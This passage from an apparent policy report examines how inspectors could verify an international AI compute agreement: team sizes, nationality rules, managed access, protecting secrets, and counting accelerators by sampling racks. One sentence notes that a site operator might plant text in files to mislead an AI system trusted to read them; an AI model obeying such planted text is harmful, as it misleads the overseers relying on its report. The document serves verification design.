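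A complete team also needs file examiners, interviewers, interpreters and people to run the operation. The next table adds these roles and includes the small example site, assuming it has two exits and inspectors check all 14 racks.

| Role | Main task | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Watch exits and search vehicles | 24 | 12 |
| Hardware specialists | Open racks, identify and count accelerators | 6 | 2 |
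| Data-centre engineers | Trace network cables, power and cooling | 4 | 2 |
| Digital forensics examiners | Preserve and examine logs and drives | 6 | 4 |
| Interviewers | Question staff and compare answers with records | 4 | 2 |
| Interpreters | Interpret interviews, translate documents | 6 | 3 |
| Command and communications | Lead, negotiate, keep the record | 5 | 3 |
| Logistics and medical staff | Transport, equipment, safety | 3 | 2 |
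| Total | | 58 | 30 |

The figures for security staff and hardware specialists follow from the calculations, and the others are rough judgements. For example, six forensics examiners and six interpreters could keep two of each on duty around the clock.

A team of 58 would exceed the CTBT's ceiling of 40. It would also take more than half of the OPCW's inspectors, who number about 100 according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University). The small site has a hundredth as many accelerators but would need about half as many people, because inspecting any building takes guards and interpreters, however few accelerators it holds.

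Only 16 of the 58 inspectors would need expert knowledge of computer hardware or data. Police and customs officers could learn the gate work, and experienced inspectors from other fields could lead the team. Recruitment would therefore be easier than finding 58 experts, although the inspection could still fail if the 16 were not good enough.

Inspectors would need enough skill to notice when a skilled technician was deceiving them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors may not operate a facility and must ask its staff to do so. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a forensics examiner would have to watch one of the operator's technicians type the commands, and notice if the computer returned a false list of files. Interviewers would need some technical knowledge too. The chemical rules let officials of the inspected state sit in on interviews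 and object to questions as irrelevant, so under similar rules an interviewer would need to be able to explain why a question about, say, a storage network mattered.

### Which nationalities may serve

The chemical treaty and the CTBT both exclude nationals of the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team. This makes it harder for either government to influence the findings or use the inspection for spying. In a dispute between the United States and China, however, this rule would exclude nationals of both countries.

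A count by Scher and colleagues gives an idea of the loss. They found 2,708 people listed as contributors to six leading AI models, all built by American or Chinese companies. The rule applies to citizenship, not employment, so an Indian or Canadian engineer at an American company could still serve. But China might object to an inspector who would return to that company after examining a Chinese competitor's computers.

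Hardware expertise is more widely spread. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. South Korea is a leading producer of the fast memory that accelerators use. But people who make chips do not necessarily know how to investigate a data centre. China, which claims Taiwan, would also be unlikely to accept Taiwanese inspectors.

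The MIRI draft instead has both the requesting and the inspected state approve the team, which could include Americans and Chinese. Rivals have often inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many members were about ten times as likely as two-party ones to use inspectors from an institution. The Uppsala group recommends a new international inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members, partly because governments would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. For a treaty that mainly restrains two countries, the missile treaties seem the closer model.

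A state with the right to approve inspectors could use it to reject the best ones. The chemical treaty limits this danger by restricting when a state can object. A state has 30 days to refuse people on the inspectors' list. It can object to others later, but those objections take another 30 days to take effect. Once notified of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone from that team. An AI agreement could combine this rule with the MIRI draft's approach. Americans and Chinese could then serve as inspectors, but neither government could reject a particular forensics examiner after learning which site the team would visit.

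A treaty would also have to limit how far states can reject inspectors in advance. If a state rejects so many chemical weapons inspectors that they can no longer do their work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. Such a referral would achieve little under the MIRI draft if the accused country had a veto on the Council.

A requesting state can also supply expertise by sending an observer, who may be one of its own nationals. In the 2002 scenario, the observer was a chemist from the US Department of Defense who understood how to produce chemical weapons. The observer may advise the team. The inspected state can refuse to admit an observer, but the final report must then record the refusal. The inspected state may have good reason to be cautious, because the observer does not share the inspectors' duty to protect secrets. In one British rehearsal, the person playing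 the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The inspected side confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse it of hiding information.

### Pay and length of service

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the frontier of AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, which are best read as orders of magnitude. The comparison probably also overstates the pay gap for most of the team, because inspectors can identify accelerators or recover deleted files without being able to design a leading model.

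Governments could afford to pay inspectors very high salaries. If all 58 people on the large-site team earned $130,000, their pay would come to $7.5 million a year. Paying the 16 specialists $500,000 each would raise the total to $13.5 million, and paying them $3 million each would raise it to $53 million, which is less than 2% of the price of the chips at the large example site. The greater difficulty may be institutional, since few international organisations could easily pay a forensics examiner many times what they pay the team leader.

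The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which the Uppsala group warns is already driving expertise away. A limit would have some advantages for AI inspections. The same researchers estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a specialist who left industry seven years ago could be several generations behind. Team leaders' skills, such as negotiating entry at a locked door, go out of date more slowly. An AI inspectorate might therefore recruit specialists for two or three years at a time and let team leaders stay much longer.

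### Standing team, roster or residents

An inspectorate could employ its people full time, call on outside experts when it needs them, or station inspectors permanently at important sites.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing teams | $40 million a year in salaries for three large-site teams | Can leave within hours |
| Roster of specialists | Under $4 million a year for training, plus pay during inspections | Depends on employers releasing people |
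| Residents | $3.9 million a year in salaries for 30 people at one site | Immediate at that site, none at an undeclared one |

The estimate for standing teams assumes the busiest year that the MIRI draft would allow in the two main countries, with 20 challenge inspections in each. If each inspection took a team three weeks, including travel and the report, the 40 inspections would take 120 team-weeks. A team that works 44 weeks a year could do about 15 inspections, so the inspectorate would need three teams, or 174 people. With specialists on $500,000, their salaries would come to about $40 million. Smaller sites would need fewer people, but travel, equipment and offices would cost extra.

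In quieter years, the same people could carry out routine inspections, as the OPCW's inspectors do. But according to Tucker, the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002, so paying for one would have meant cancelling routine visits. In the workshop's scenario, plenty of inspectors were available only because a shortage of money had left most of the 200 without routine work. An AI inspectorate would need a reserve fund so that an accusation against one site did not reduce checks on others.

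A roster of specialists would cost much less than full-time staff. It could follow the CTBT model, under which member states nominate experts and the organisation trains them. An expert who earns $500,000 a year costs about $10,000 a week. Three large-site teams need 48 specialists, and a roster of 96 would allow for some being unavailable. Paying all 96 for four weeks of training a year would cost $3.8 million, compared with $24 million to employ 48 full time. Their knowledge would also stay current because they would continue to work in the field. But an employer might refuse to release someone at an hour's notice, and many employers would be AI companies with an interest in the inspection's result.

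The best-known resident inspectors were the Americans at Votkinsk, a missile factory in Russia. Under the INF Treaty, 30 of them lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked the vehicles that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The American presence totaled 390 person-years, which would cost about $51 million at $130,000 per inspector per year. The inspectors could not enter the factory, so an AI agreement that also required inspectors in the server rooms would need more people or would have to rely on cameras at the gates.

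Fewer inspectors can be enough where the operator mostly cooperates. Scher and colleagues note that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Within minutes of an accusation, two resident inspectors at a declared data centre could seal a room or demand that a training run stop.

Foreign inspectors living beside declared sites could drive to the gates of a secret warehouse nearby. If a country had 20 declared sites with two resident inspectors each, guarding the large example site's exits would take 24 of the 40. A state might even welcome a false accusation if it drew inspectors away from a data centre where the state wanted to cheat. Resident inspectors could safely cover the gates for the first few hours, provided a standing security team then relieved them.

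Whether a roster could supply the specialists depends on how soon the inspectors enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for undeclared sites would give an engineer five days to leave work and fly in. If an AI agreement required entry within 24 hours, many people on the roster would arrive late, and the inspectorate would have to employ at least one full set of specialists. For the large example site, one set would be 16 people and cost about $8 million a year.

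## Protecting secrets while giving access

Under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may cover equipment and switch off screens. This can protect secrets on a computer while still letting inspectors find a tank of nerve agent. At an AI site, the evidence is likely to be on the same computer as the secrets, so even a team with all the right specialists could learn very little if the state covered the racks and switched off the screens.

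### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the people who run a site to brief inspectors before they go in. They must explain the site's layout and safety rules, say which staff and records are available, and provide a scale map of every structure. The inspected state may also name equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. According to Tucker, chemical companies have given some of the best briefings during routine inspections, whereas hosts in exercises at American military sites tended to say as little as possible.

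The team then writes an inspection plan listing the areas it wants to enter and what it wants to do there. It must show this plan to the inspected state, which then learns where the inspectors will look. The experts at Tucker's workshop suggested a list of buildings that is specific for the first day and vaguer for later days, so that the team keeps some surprise.

The two sides next negotiate how much access the inspectors will have to particular rooms, whether they may take samples, and which tasks the site's own staff will perform for them. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and use more intrusive ones only as necessary. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

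If the inspected state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The rule requires only reasonable effort, so a state could apparently comply and still fail to convince the inspectors. It is also unclear who would prevail in a deadlock. Tucker reports that the inspected state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspection team agrees, but the annex describes the protective measures as the state's right.

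Random selection is one of these measures. In the workshop's fictional case, the accused government let inspectors enter five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. If one room had contained the forbidden work, the inspectors would have had only a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Some of the experts thought this was a misuse of the technique, which works best when the rooms or buildings look alike and serve the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. Several would have preferred to walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms.

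Random selection suits racks of accelerators because they are more like bunkers than laboratories. If half the racks at the large example site had taken part in a forbidden run and still held traces of it, a random choice of five would include at least one of them about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The owner could keep the other 1,384 closed. Random selection would work much less well for storage, because a single cabinet might hold the only surviving checkpoint. An AI agreement could reasonably let inspectors sample the accelerators but require the owner to preserve all the storage.

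### Which permissions would have to change

The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly lets the inspected state cover computers, log off systems and turn off devices that display data. These measures barely hinder a chemical inspection, since covering a computer does not hide a reactor vessel. An AI agreement with the same permissions would let the warehouse's owner lawfully conceal nearly everything the inspectors came to see. The replacements in the table are suggestions, and no agreement contains them.

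| Chemical rule | Problem at an AI site | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Plans for a training run could go with them | Keep papers in a sealed room until both sides have sorted them |
| Cover equipment, including computers | Hides accelerators and cables | Allow covers only on equipment that inspectors have identified as irrelevant |
| Log off systems and turn off displays | Hides running jobs and may end them | Leave systems running, but keep screens out of view until both sides agree what to display |
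| Test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products | No equivalent list exists | Agree a list of questions about a run's size, date and starting model |
| Choose areas at random | May miss the relevant storage | Sample racks, but preserve all storage |
| Admit only individual inspectors | One person may not understand both hardware and data | Admit a hardware specialist and a forensics examiner together |

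The principle of starting with the least intrusive method also needs changing. Inspectors who spent a day walking around before they asked for a file might find that it had disappeared. An agreement could instead have both sides copy memory and drives as soon as the team entered. They would encrypt the copies with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither could read them alone, and then negotiate over which parts anyone might open. The inspected state would still have to trust the encryption, and it would understandably be nervous about a second copy of its most valuable files.

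### What owners would fear losing

A company would probably worry most about its model weights, because anyone who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. Training methods are harder to protect, because a forensics examiner who saw how the company prepared its data or adjusted its training code might remember the idea, and a search at the gate could not stop them from leaving with it. The drives could also hold data belonging to customers who had not been accused of anything.

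Chip layouts and network connections might show a competitor how the owner gets more useful work from the same hardware. They could also reveal security weaknesses, such as an unguarded cable or a server that accepts remote commands. Revealing these weaknesses would be especially alarming under the MIRI draft, which allows attacks on a site in some circumstances, because a government that inspected the site might later bomb it.

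States have further reasons to worry if their armed forces or intelligence services use the same machines. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in his arms control article *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspectors checking whether a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which data centres did national security work. He draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian industry, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts AI computing between the two, because a large cluster is easy to recognise but can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips.

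Fear of losing trade secrets has hindered inspections before. In the 1990s, it led American drug companies to lobby against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this episode in recommending that data-centre inspections cover only the largest clusters. That would spare most companies but also exempt the small example site, the kind that most needs an inspection.

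### Eavesdropping through inspectors in Iraq

The fear of spying has some basis in what happened to UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles after the Gulf War. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and much of its equipment and intelligence. For years Iraq accused it of spying, usually while obstructing its work.

In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States intercept Iraqi communications. The inspectors had a legitimate reason to listen, since they wanted to know how Iraq moved forbidden material before inspections. But some of the units suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same conversations could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone.

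The Washington Post published a more damaging account that March. It reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The equipment still relayed the pictures, as Iraq had been told it would, so checking whether the cameras worked would not have revealed the spying.

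By then UNSCOM had left Iraq, shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and it never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. They began work in Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after their predecessors had left. The spying reports were only part of the reason for this gap, because Iraq had stopped cooperating before they appeared, but they made it harder to dismiss Iraq's complaint as an excuse.

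### Equipment that keeps the secrets on site

An AI agreement could require the inspectors' computers to stay at the site permanently. The team would examine files on machines with no network connection and leave with only a report that both sides had read. The rules for chemical weapons inspections are weaker and only forbid inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Compliance with such a rule would be hard to check for digital files, because someone can copy them in minutes without changing the originals.

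The inspected state would still worry about what was inside the machines, as the Iraqi relays suggest it should. The inspectors could reassure it by bringing ten identical computers and letting it choose five at random to dismantle and one of the other five for the inspection. If the inspectors had secretly altered one of the ten, the state would have a 50% chance of finding it, while the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of using it. The inspectors would need to guard the chosen machine until they had finished, so that the state could not alter it. This would not help if all ten computers had a flaw that the state's engineers could not recognise.

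### Instruments that give only an agreed answer

Some instruments can protect secrets by measuring very little. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. They did not have to open the missiles or study the warheads' design.

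Chemical inspectors have a similar tool, "blinding" software, which hides part of a laboratory result. At its strictest setting, it reports only whether a sample contains a chemical from the treaty's most dangerous category. Tucker notes that the chemist cannot tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. The workshop's experts suggested instead analysing samples in front of the inspected state's officials, so that both sides can see the full result.

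For AI, the equivalent would be a program that read the logs and checkpoints and reported only whether a run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Suppose the inspectors knew that a run was between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP and could ask whether it was above any number they chose. By halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time, they could find its size to within 1% after ten questions. Inspectors who could ask only about the draft's limits would learn much less.

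The program would also need a computer that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that could run only software approved by both sides and keep the data hidden from both. They warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also consider using an AI system trusted by both sides to read the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Such a system could answer more complicated questions than a fixed program, but this approach depends on favourable developments in AI, and an operator might plant text in the files to mislead the system.

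Baker and colleagues propose small computer clusters that both sides could physically guard and use for confidential analysis, but they list building them among the unfinished tasks. A rapid inspection could use such a cluster only if the two governments had built and tested it long before the accusation.

### Neutral staff and military sites

Neutral inspectors would reduce the danger of a government choosing its own spies for the team, but a government could still recruit an inspector from another country or tamper with equipment. According to The Washington Post, UNSCOM did not know about the hidden antennas. Neutral staff therefore need control over their equipment and independence from the governments that pay for it. They also need rules on later employment, because a forensics examiner could take a company's methods to a competitor years after the inspection.

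For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access by foreign inspectors. This seems sensible at a declared military data centre where both sides have already installed the equipment for those checks. An undeclared site would have no such equipment, so less physical access would mean less evidence. A state could also station a few soldiers at an undeclared site and call it military. The lighter rules should therefore apply only to sites that the state declared as military before anyone accused it, and only while the automated checks there are working.

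A better protection is to keep unrelated secrets away from AI sites. In the 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from military installations and from data centres that do other work. Inspectors could then see more of an AI site without seeing military or other unrelated work. Governments would have to accept the burden of separate sites years before any inspection, and they may want their most sensitive AI systems on military bases because the bases are well guarded.

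As a fallback, the draft would require machines whose use nobody can check to be switched off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stayed off. This could stop a violation without exposing any files, but it would not resolve the accusation about past training. Switching off a military system in daily use might also be unacceptable.

### The British finding and a live cluster

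British officials spent years practising how to protect secrets during chemical inspections of government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that some form of access was possible at even the most sensitive building, but that it should not be unlimited and needed careful preparation. The officials also learned to be open wherever they had no security concern, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them. But when a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected he was leading them away from something.

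The finding probably carries over to the building that houses a computing cluster. An owner could cover unrelated equipment, turn the screens away and let inspectors walk between the racks without touching them. The inspectors could confirm that accelerators were there and count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this sort of visit as possible now. It also cites earlier research on the most demanding kind of AI audit, which combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and monitoring for deception. The researchers considered that kind of audit not yet feasible.

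It is much less certain that the finding applies to the data. A host can close a door between a secret laboratory and a suspected one, but a cluster may keep customers' files, permitted models and the disputed checkpoint in the same storage system. Someone must search that system to separate them, and the searcher either sees the secrets or controls what the inspectors see. Careful preparation is also riskier here because it gives a dishonest owner time to delete logs.

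The British exercises were designed mainly to test whether a host could protect its secrets, so they are weaker evidence on whether the remaining access was enough to expose a violation. For an AI agreement, the useful next exercise would be to hide a forbidden run on a working cluster and see whether inspectors could find it under the proposed rules, while another team recorded every secret the inspectors learned.

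### Daley's argument and the case against it

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He begins with the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The right number depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate, so scientists could not have calculated it. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required such inspections.

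Daley expects the same problem to reinforce itself with AI. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections, and these increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same records, including records inspectors stored years earlier.

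Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. He mentions research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but does not think it settles the question for a whole agreement.

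The most optimistic answers come from earlier research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that even this work may need checking. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation after a few years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose devices in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking that could support one another, so no single check would have to expose everything.

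*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a related proposal that automated checks protect privacy by default and people see the information only when necessary. This could slow Daley's cycle by making intrusive access less common. But a challenge inspection is one of the cases where intrusive access would still be needed, since it begins when someone already has a reason for suspicion.

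The disagreement therefore depends heavily on the kind of site. Harack and colleagues do not claim that their scheme could work today, and it relies on devices installed in advance. A secret warehouse would not have these devices, so inspectors would need physical access, which Scher and Thiergart say can often substitute for missing technology. Daley worries about this kind of substitution because it provides assurance by exposing sensitive information. However, one visit about one suspected run would give a foreign government far less to analyse than years of continuous records from every data centre in the country.

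Joint work on the equipment would help with both kinds of site. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for verification research that both countries can trust and acknowledges that the available methods differ in maturity. Daley also wants joint tests before governments fix their negotiating positions. A test on an invented model with invented customer data could show what an instrument detects and what it leaks, without either country having to open a real data centre.

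## What inspectors can establish about the hardware

Inspectors would probably start with the machines while the two governments argued about the data, because counting racks reveals fewer secrets than reading files. No agreement sets out how to do this at an AI site, so the sequence described here is an inference from what chemical and nuclear inspectors do.

### From the gate to the server room

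Inspectors would first confirm that they were at the right building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors use approved location-finding equipment and check their position against landmarks on a map. The same checks would stop a host from driving the team to the wrong building on an industrial estate with a dozen similar sheds.

They would then compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors regularly check the layout of declared facilities, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A secret warehouse would have no plans on file, so the team would have to use the host's map and satellite images. Images from before the roof went on might show a basement, or a trench for cables to the building next door. Recent images can show chillers and rows of backup generators, which the Federation of American Scientists describes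 as typical of large data centres. The inspectors could mark each of these on a plan before they arrived, then ask which room it served. The images would not show all the equipment, because water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, as substations sometimes are in hot countries.

Concealed rooms are a realistic worry at a small site. Fourteen racks, each 60 cm wide, make a row 8.4 metres long, which would fit in a space three metres deep behind a false wall. A laser range finder would reveal the space if, for example, the hall measured 100 metres outside and 97 inside. The racks would also need thick cables through the wall to supply 1.7 megawatts of electricity, and large pipes or ducts to remove the same amount of heat. Inspectors could follow these from the transformers and chillers to wherever they ended.

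Once inside, the team should number and photograph every rack before opening any. At 15 seconds per rack, a pair of inspectors would need six minutes or less at the small example site and nearly six hours at the large one.

Identifying the accelerators takes longer, and a mistake could reverse the finding, because chips that look alike can differ greatly in speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China as a slower version of the H100. Its peak speed is about 148 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a sixth of the H100's. A thousand H20s at 40% utilisation would need more than six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with 29 days for the small example site. If the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 H100s is converted by peak speed, a state could legally keep 106 H20s in an undeclared building, whereas a hundred H100s there would be a serious violation.

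Wasil and colleagues suggest giving AI chips unique identifiers, which inspectors would match against the declared inventory while looking for signs of tampering. But an owner could replace a label or alter the software that reports a chip's model. Inspectors could also time a calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows takes 2 × 16,384³ = 8.8 × 10^12 operations, so an H100 needs at least 9 milliseconds and an H20 at least 59. A result of 12 milliseconds would rule out an H20, but a result of 60 would not rule out an H100, because the owner can slow a fast chip down. Inspectors would still have to open some servers and examine the chips. They should also copy the machines' memory before running any test, since the test would overwrite evidence.

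Tracing the network shows which accelerators could have worked together. Inspectors would note the speed of each link and follow the cables from the racks to the switches that join them. They should pay particular attention to fibres that leave the building. Telecom engineers measure the length of a fibre by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflection, which returns after about 10 microseconds for each kilometre of fibre. If the reflection came back after 8 microseconds, the fibre would be about 800 metres long and might end in another hall full of accelerators. The inspectors would need the host's permission or a second inspection request to look there.

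Finally, the inspectors would compare the machines they found with the building's power and cooling. Suppose the warehouse's main meter shows 2.6 megawatts with everything running. The 14 racks account for about 1.7 megawatts, and cooling might add 20%, bringing the total to about 2.0. The remaining 0.6 megawatts could supply four more racks, or 288 accelerators, somewhere the inspectors have not been. The owner may have an innocent explanation, such as cold storage or a workshop, which the inspectors could check.

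### How many racks to open

At the small example site, inspectors could open all 14 racks. At the large one, they would have to take a sample. Let d be the share of racks that are discrepant, meaning that their contents differ from what the state has declared, and let n be the number of racks that inspectors choose at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − d of landing on a correct rack, so the chance that all n are correct is about (1 − d)^n. It follows that

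chance of finding at least one discrepancy ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5% of the racks are discrepant, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95%. The true chance is slightly higher, because the formula assumes inspectors could pick the same rack twice, which they would not do.

| Share of racks that are discrepant | Number at the large example site | Random racks needed for 95% confidence |
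|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 695 | 5 |
| 10% | 139 | 29 |
| 5% | 69 | 59 |
| 1% | 14 | 299 |

The last row matters because the small example site has 14 racks in total. A state could hide that site's entire capacity among the racks of a declared data centre, and inspectors who sampled 59 racks would find at least one of the hidden ones only about 45% of the time. For such rare discrepancies, the formula overstates the sample needed. An exact calculation gives 267 racks instead of 299, which is still nearly a fifth of the racks in the building.

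The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a discrepant rack whenever they open one. In an hour, two people might examine only half of a rack's 18 processor trays. If each discrepant rack had a single altered tray, they would notice it half the time. This has the same effect as halving d, so inspecting 59 racks would give a 78% chance of finding a discrepancy, and the inspectors would have to inspect 119 to get back to 95%.

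If 5% or more of the racks had been discrepant, inspectors would probably have found at least one in the sample. A clean sample therefore doesn't establish a 95% chance that the operator is honest, and several dozen discrepant racks, each with 72 accelerators, could remain.

All of this fails if the inspected state chooses the racks. With 69 discrepant racks in the hall, the state could offer the other 1,320 one after another and the inspectors would never find a discrepancy. A supposedly random list from the state's own computer is no better. To pick a rack, the two sides could instead each write down a secret number from 1 to 1,389, reveal both, add them, and subtract 1,389 if the total exceeds 1,389. Neither side could steer the result as long as each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's. The inspectors should draw the racks one at a time, or seal all the chosen racks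 at once, because a state that knew in advance which racks they would open could change the contents.

Sampling cannot detect chips in another building. If the state had moved 5% of its accelerators across the road and corrected its declaration, every rack in the hall would match the declaration and d would be zero. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. According to Baker, the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. He finds no known major failure of the stronger system that followed, under which inspectors also investigate suspicious undeclared sites.

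### From a count to a capacity

Inspectors could turn the count into a capacity with the formula for total FLOP. Suppose they find the small example site and electricity bills show that it has been running for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, its capacity over that period is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That much computing is enough for three training runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 310 runs at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, or three months of answering a chatbot's users. Capacity shows only what a site could have done, so inspectors would need other evidence to establish how it was used.

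How much an accelerator count matters depends on the accusation. Under the MIRI draft, a thousand accelerators in an undeclared building are a violation regardless of what they have been computing, so the count would be enough to establish the violation. If the state had declared the building and was accused of an illegal training run there, the same count would show only that the accusation could be true.

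An emptied hall is harder to interpret. The transformers, cables and cooling pipes would probably still be there, as the electrical equipment was at Tarmiya in Iraq, and inspectors could use them to estimate the most computing hardware the hall could have supported. If cooling adds 20% to the computers' power use, a 5-megawatt supply leaves about 4.2 megawatts for the computers. That could run at most 34 racks of 120 kilowatts each, or about 2,450 accelerators like those at the example sites. They could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The same power could instead run about 400 racks of ordinary servers at 10 kilowatts each.

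The power distribution would help inspectors distinguish between these possibilities. Thirty-four marked positions, each with heavy cables and connections for liquid cooling, would suggest AI racks much more strongly than 400 positions with ordinary sockets. But inspectors could not tell from the fittings which chips had stood there, or whether the owner had ever installed any. Data centres often have spare capacity because owners expect to expand or want a second supply in case the first fails.

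### How the United States checks exported chips

Officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already visit foreign buyers to check on controlled goods, including AI chips. BIS analysts pick out risky shipments from shipping and licensing records and intelligence reports, and an export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether the goods are accounted for and being used as intended. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. The total covers all controlled products, so the number of visits to AI data centres must be smaller.

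Officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 12 officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A congresswoman put the number at 11 in February 2026, as reported in Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). Each officer therefore averaged roughly 140 checks a year, or nearly three a week, so a typical visit cannot be anything like an 84-hour inspection by a team of 30. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

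Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement, told Congress in February that violators exploit these limited numbers. In July, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, said 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and asked for money to raise that number to 65. The increase from 11 to 25 may partly reflect posts that BIS had funded but not yet filled.

Access in China has depended on politics. Beijing allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to a US official quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. That month BIS introduced a rule that would move a company from a list of unverified buyers to a trade sanctions list if its government's lack of cooperation prevented a check within 60 days, the South China Morning Post reported. BIS then completed more than 90 checks. In September 2024 the same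 official praised China's improved cooperation, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). In February 2026 Peters said he had not yet seen evidence that China was blocking requests for extended periods, Lokmat Times reported.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Its figures combine mainland China with Hong Kong, which may explain why they include checks from the years when Beijing was refusing them.

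| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks per 100,000 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 9.7 |

Even these numbers are slightly too high. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's records, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. BIS managers did not know this until the audit. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put Chinese parties on a watch list after an unsatisfactory result. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistakes, and its visits would achieve little if nobody read the reports.

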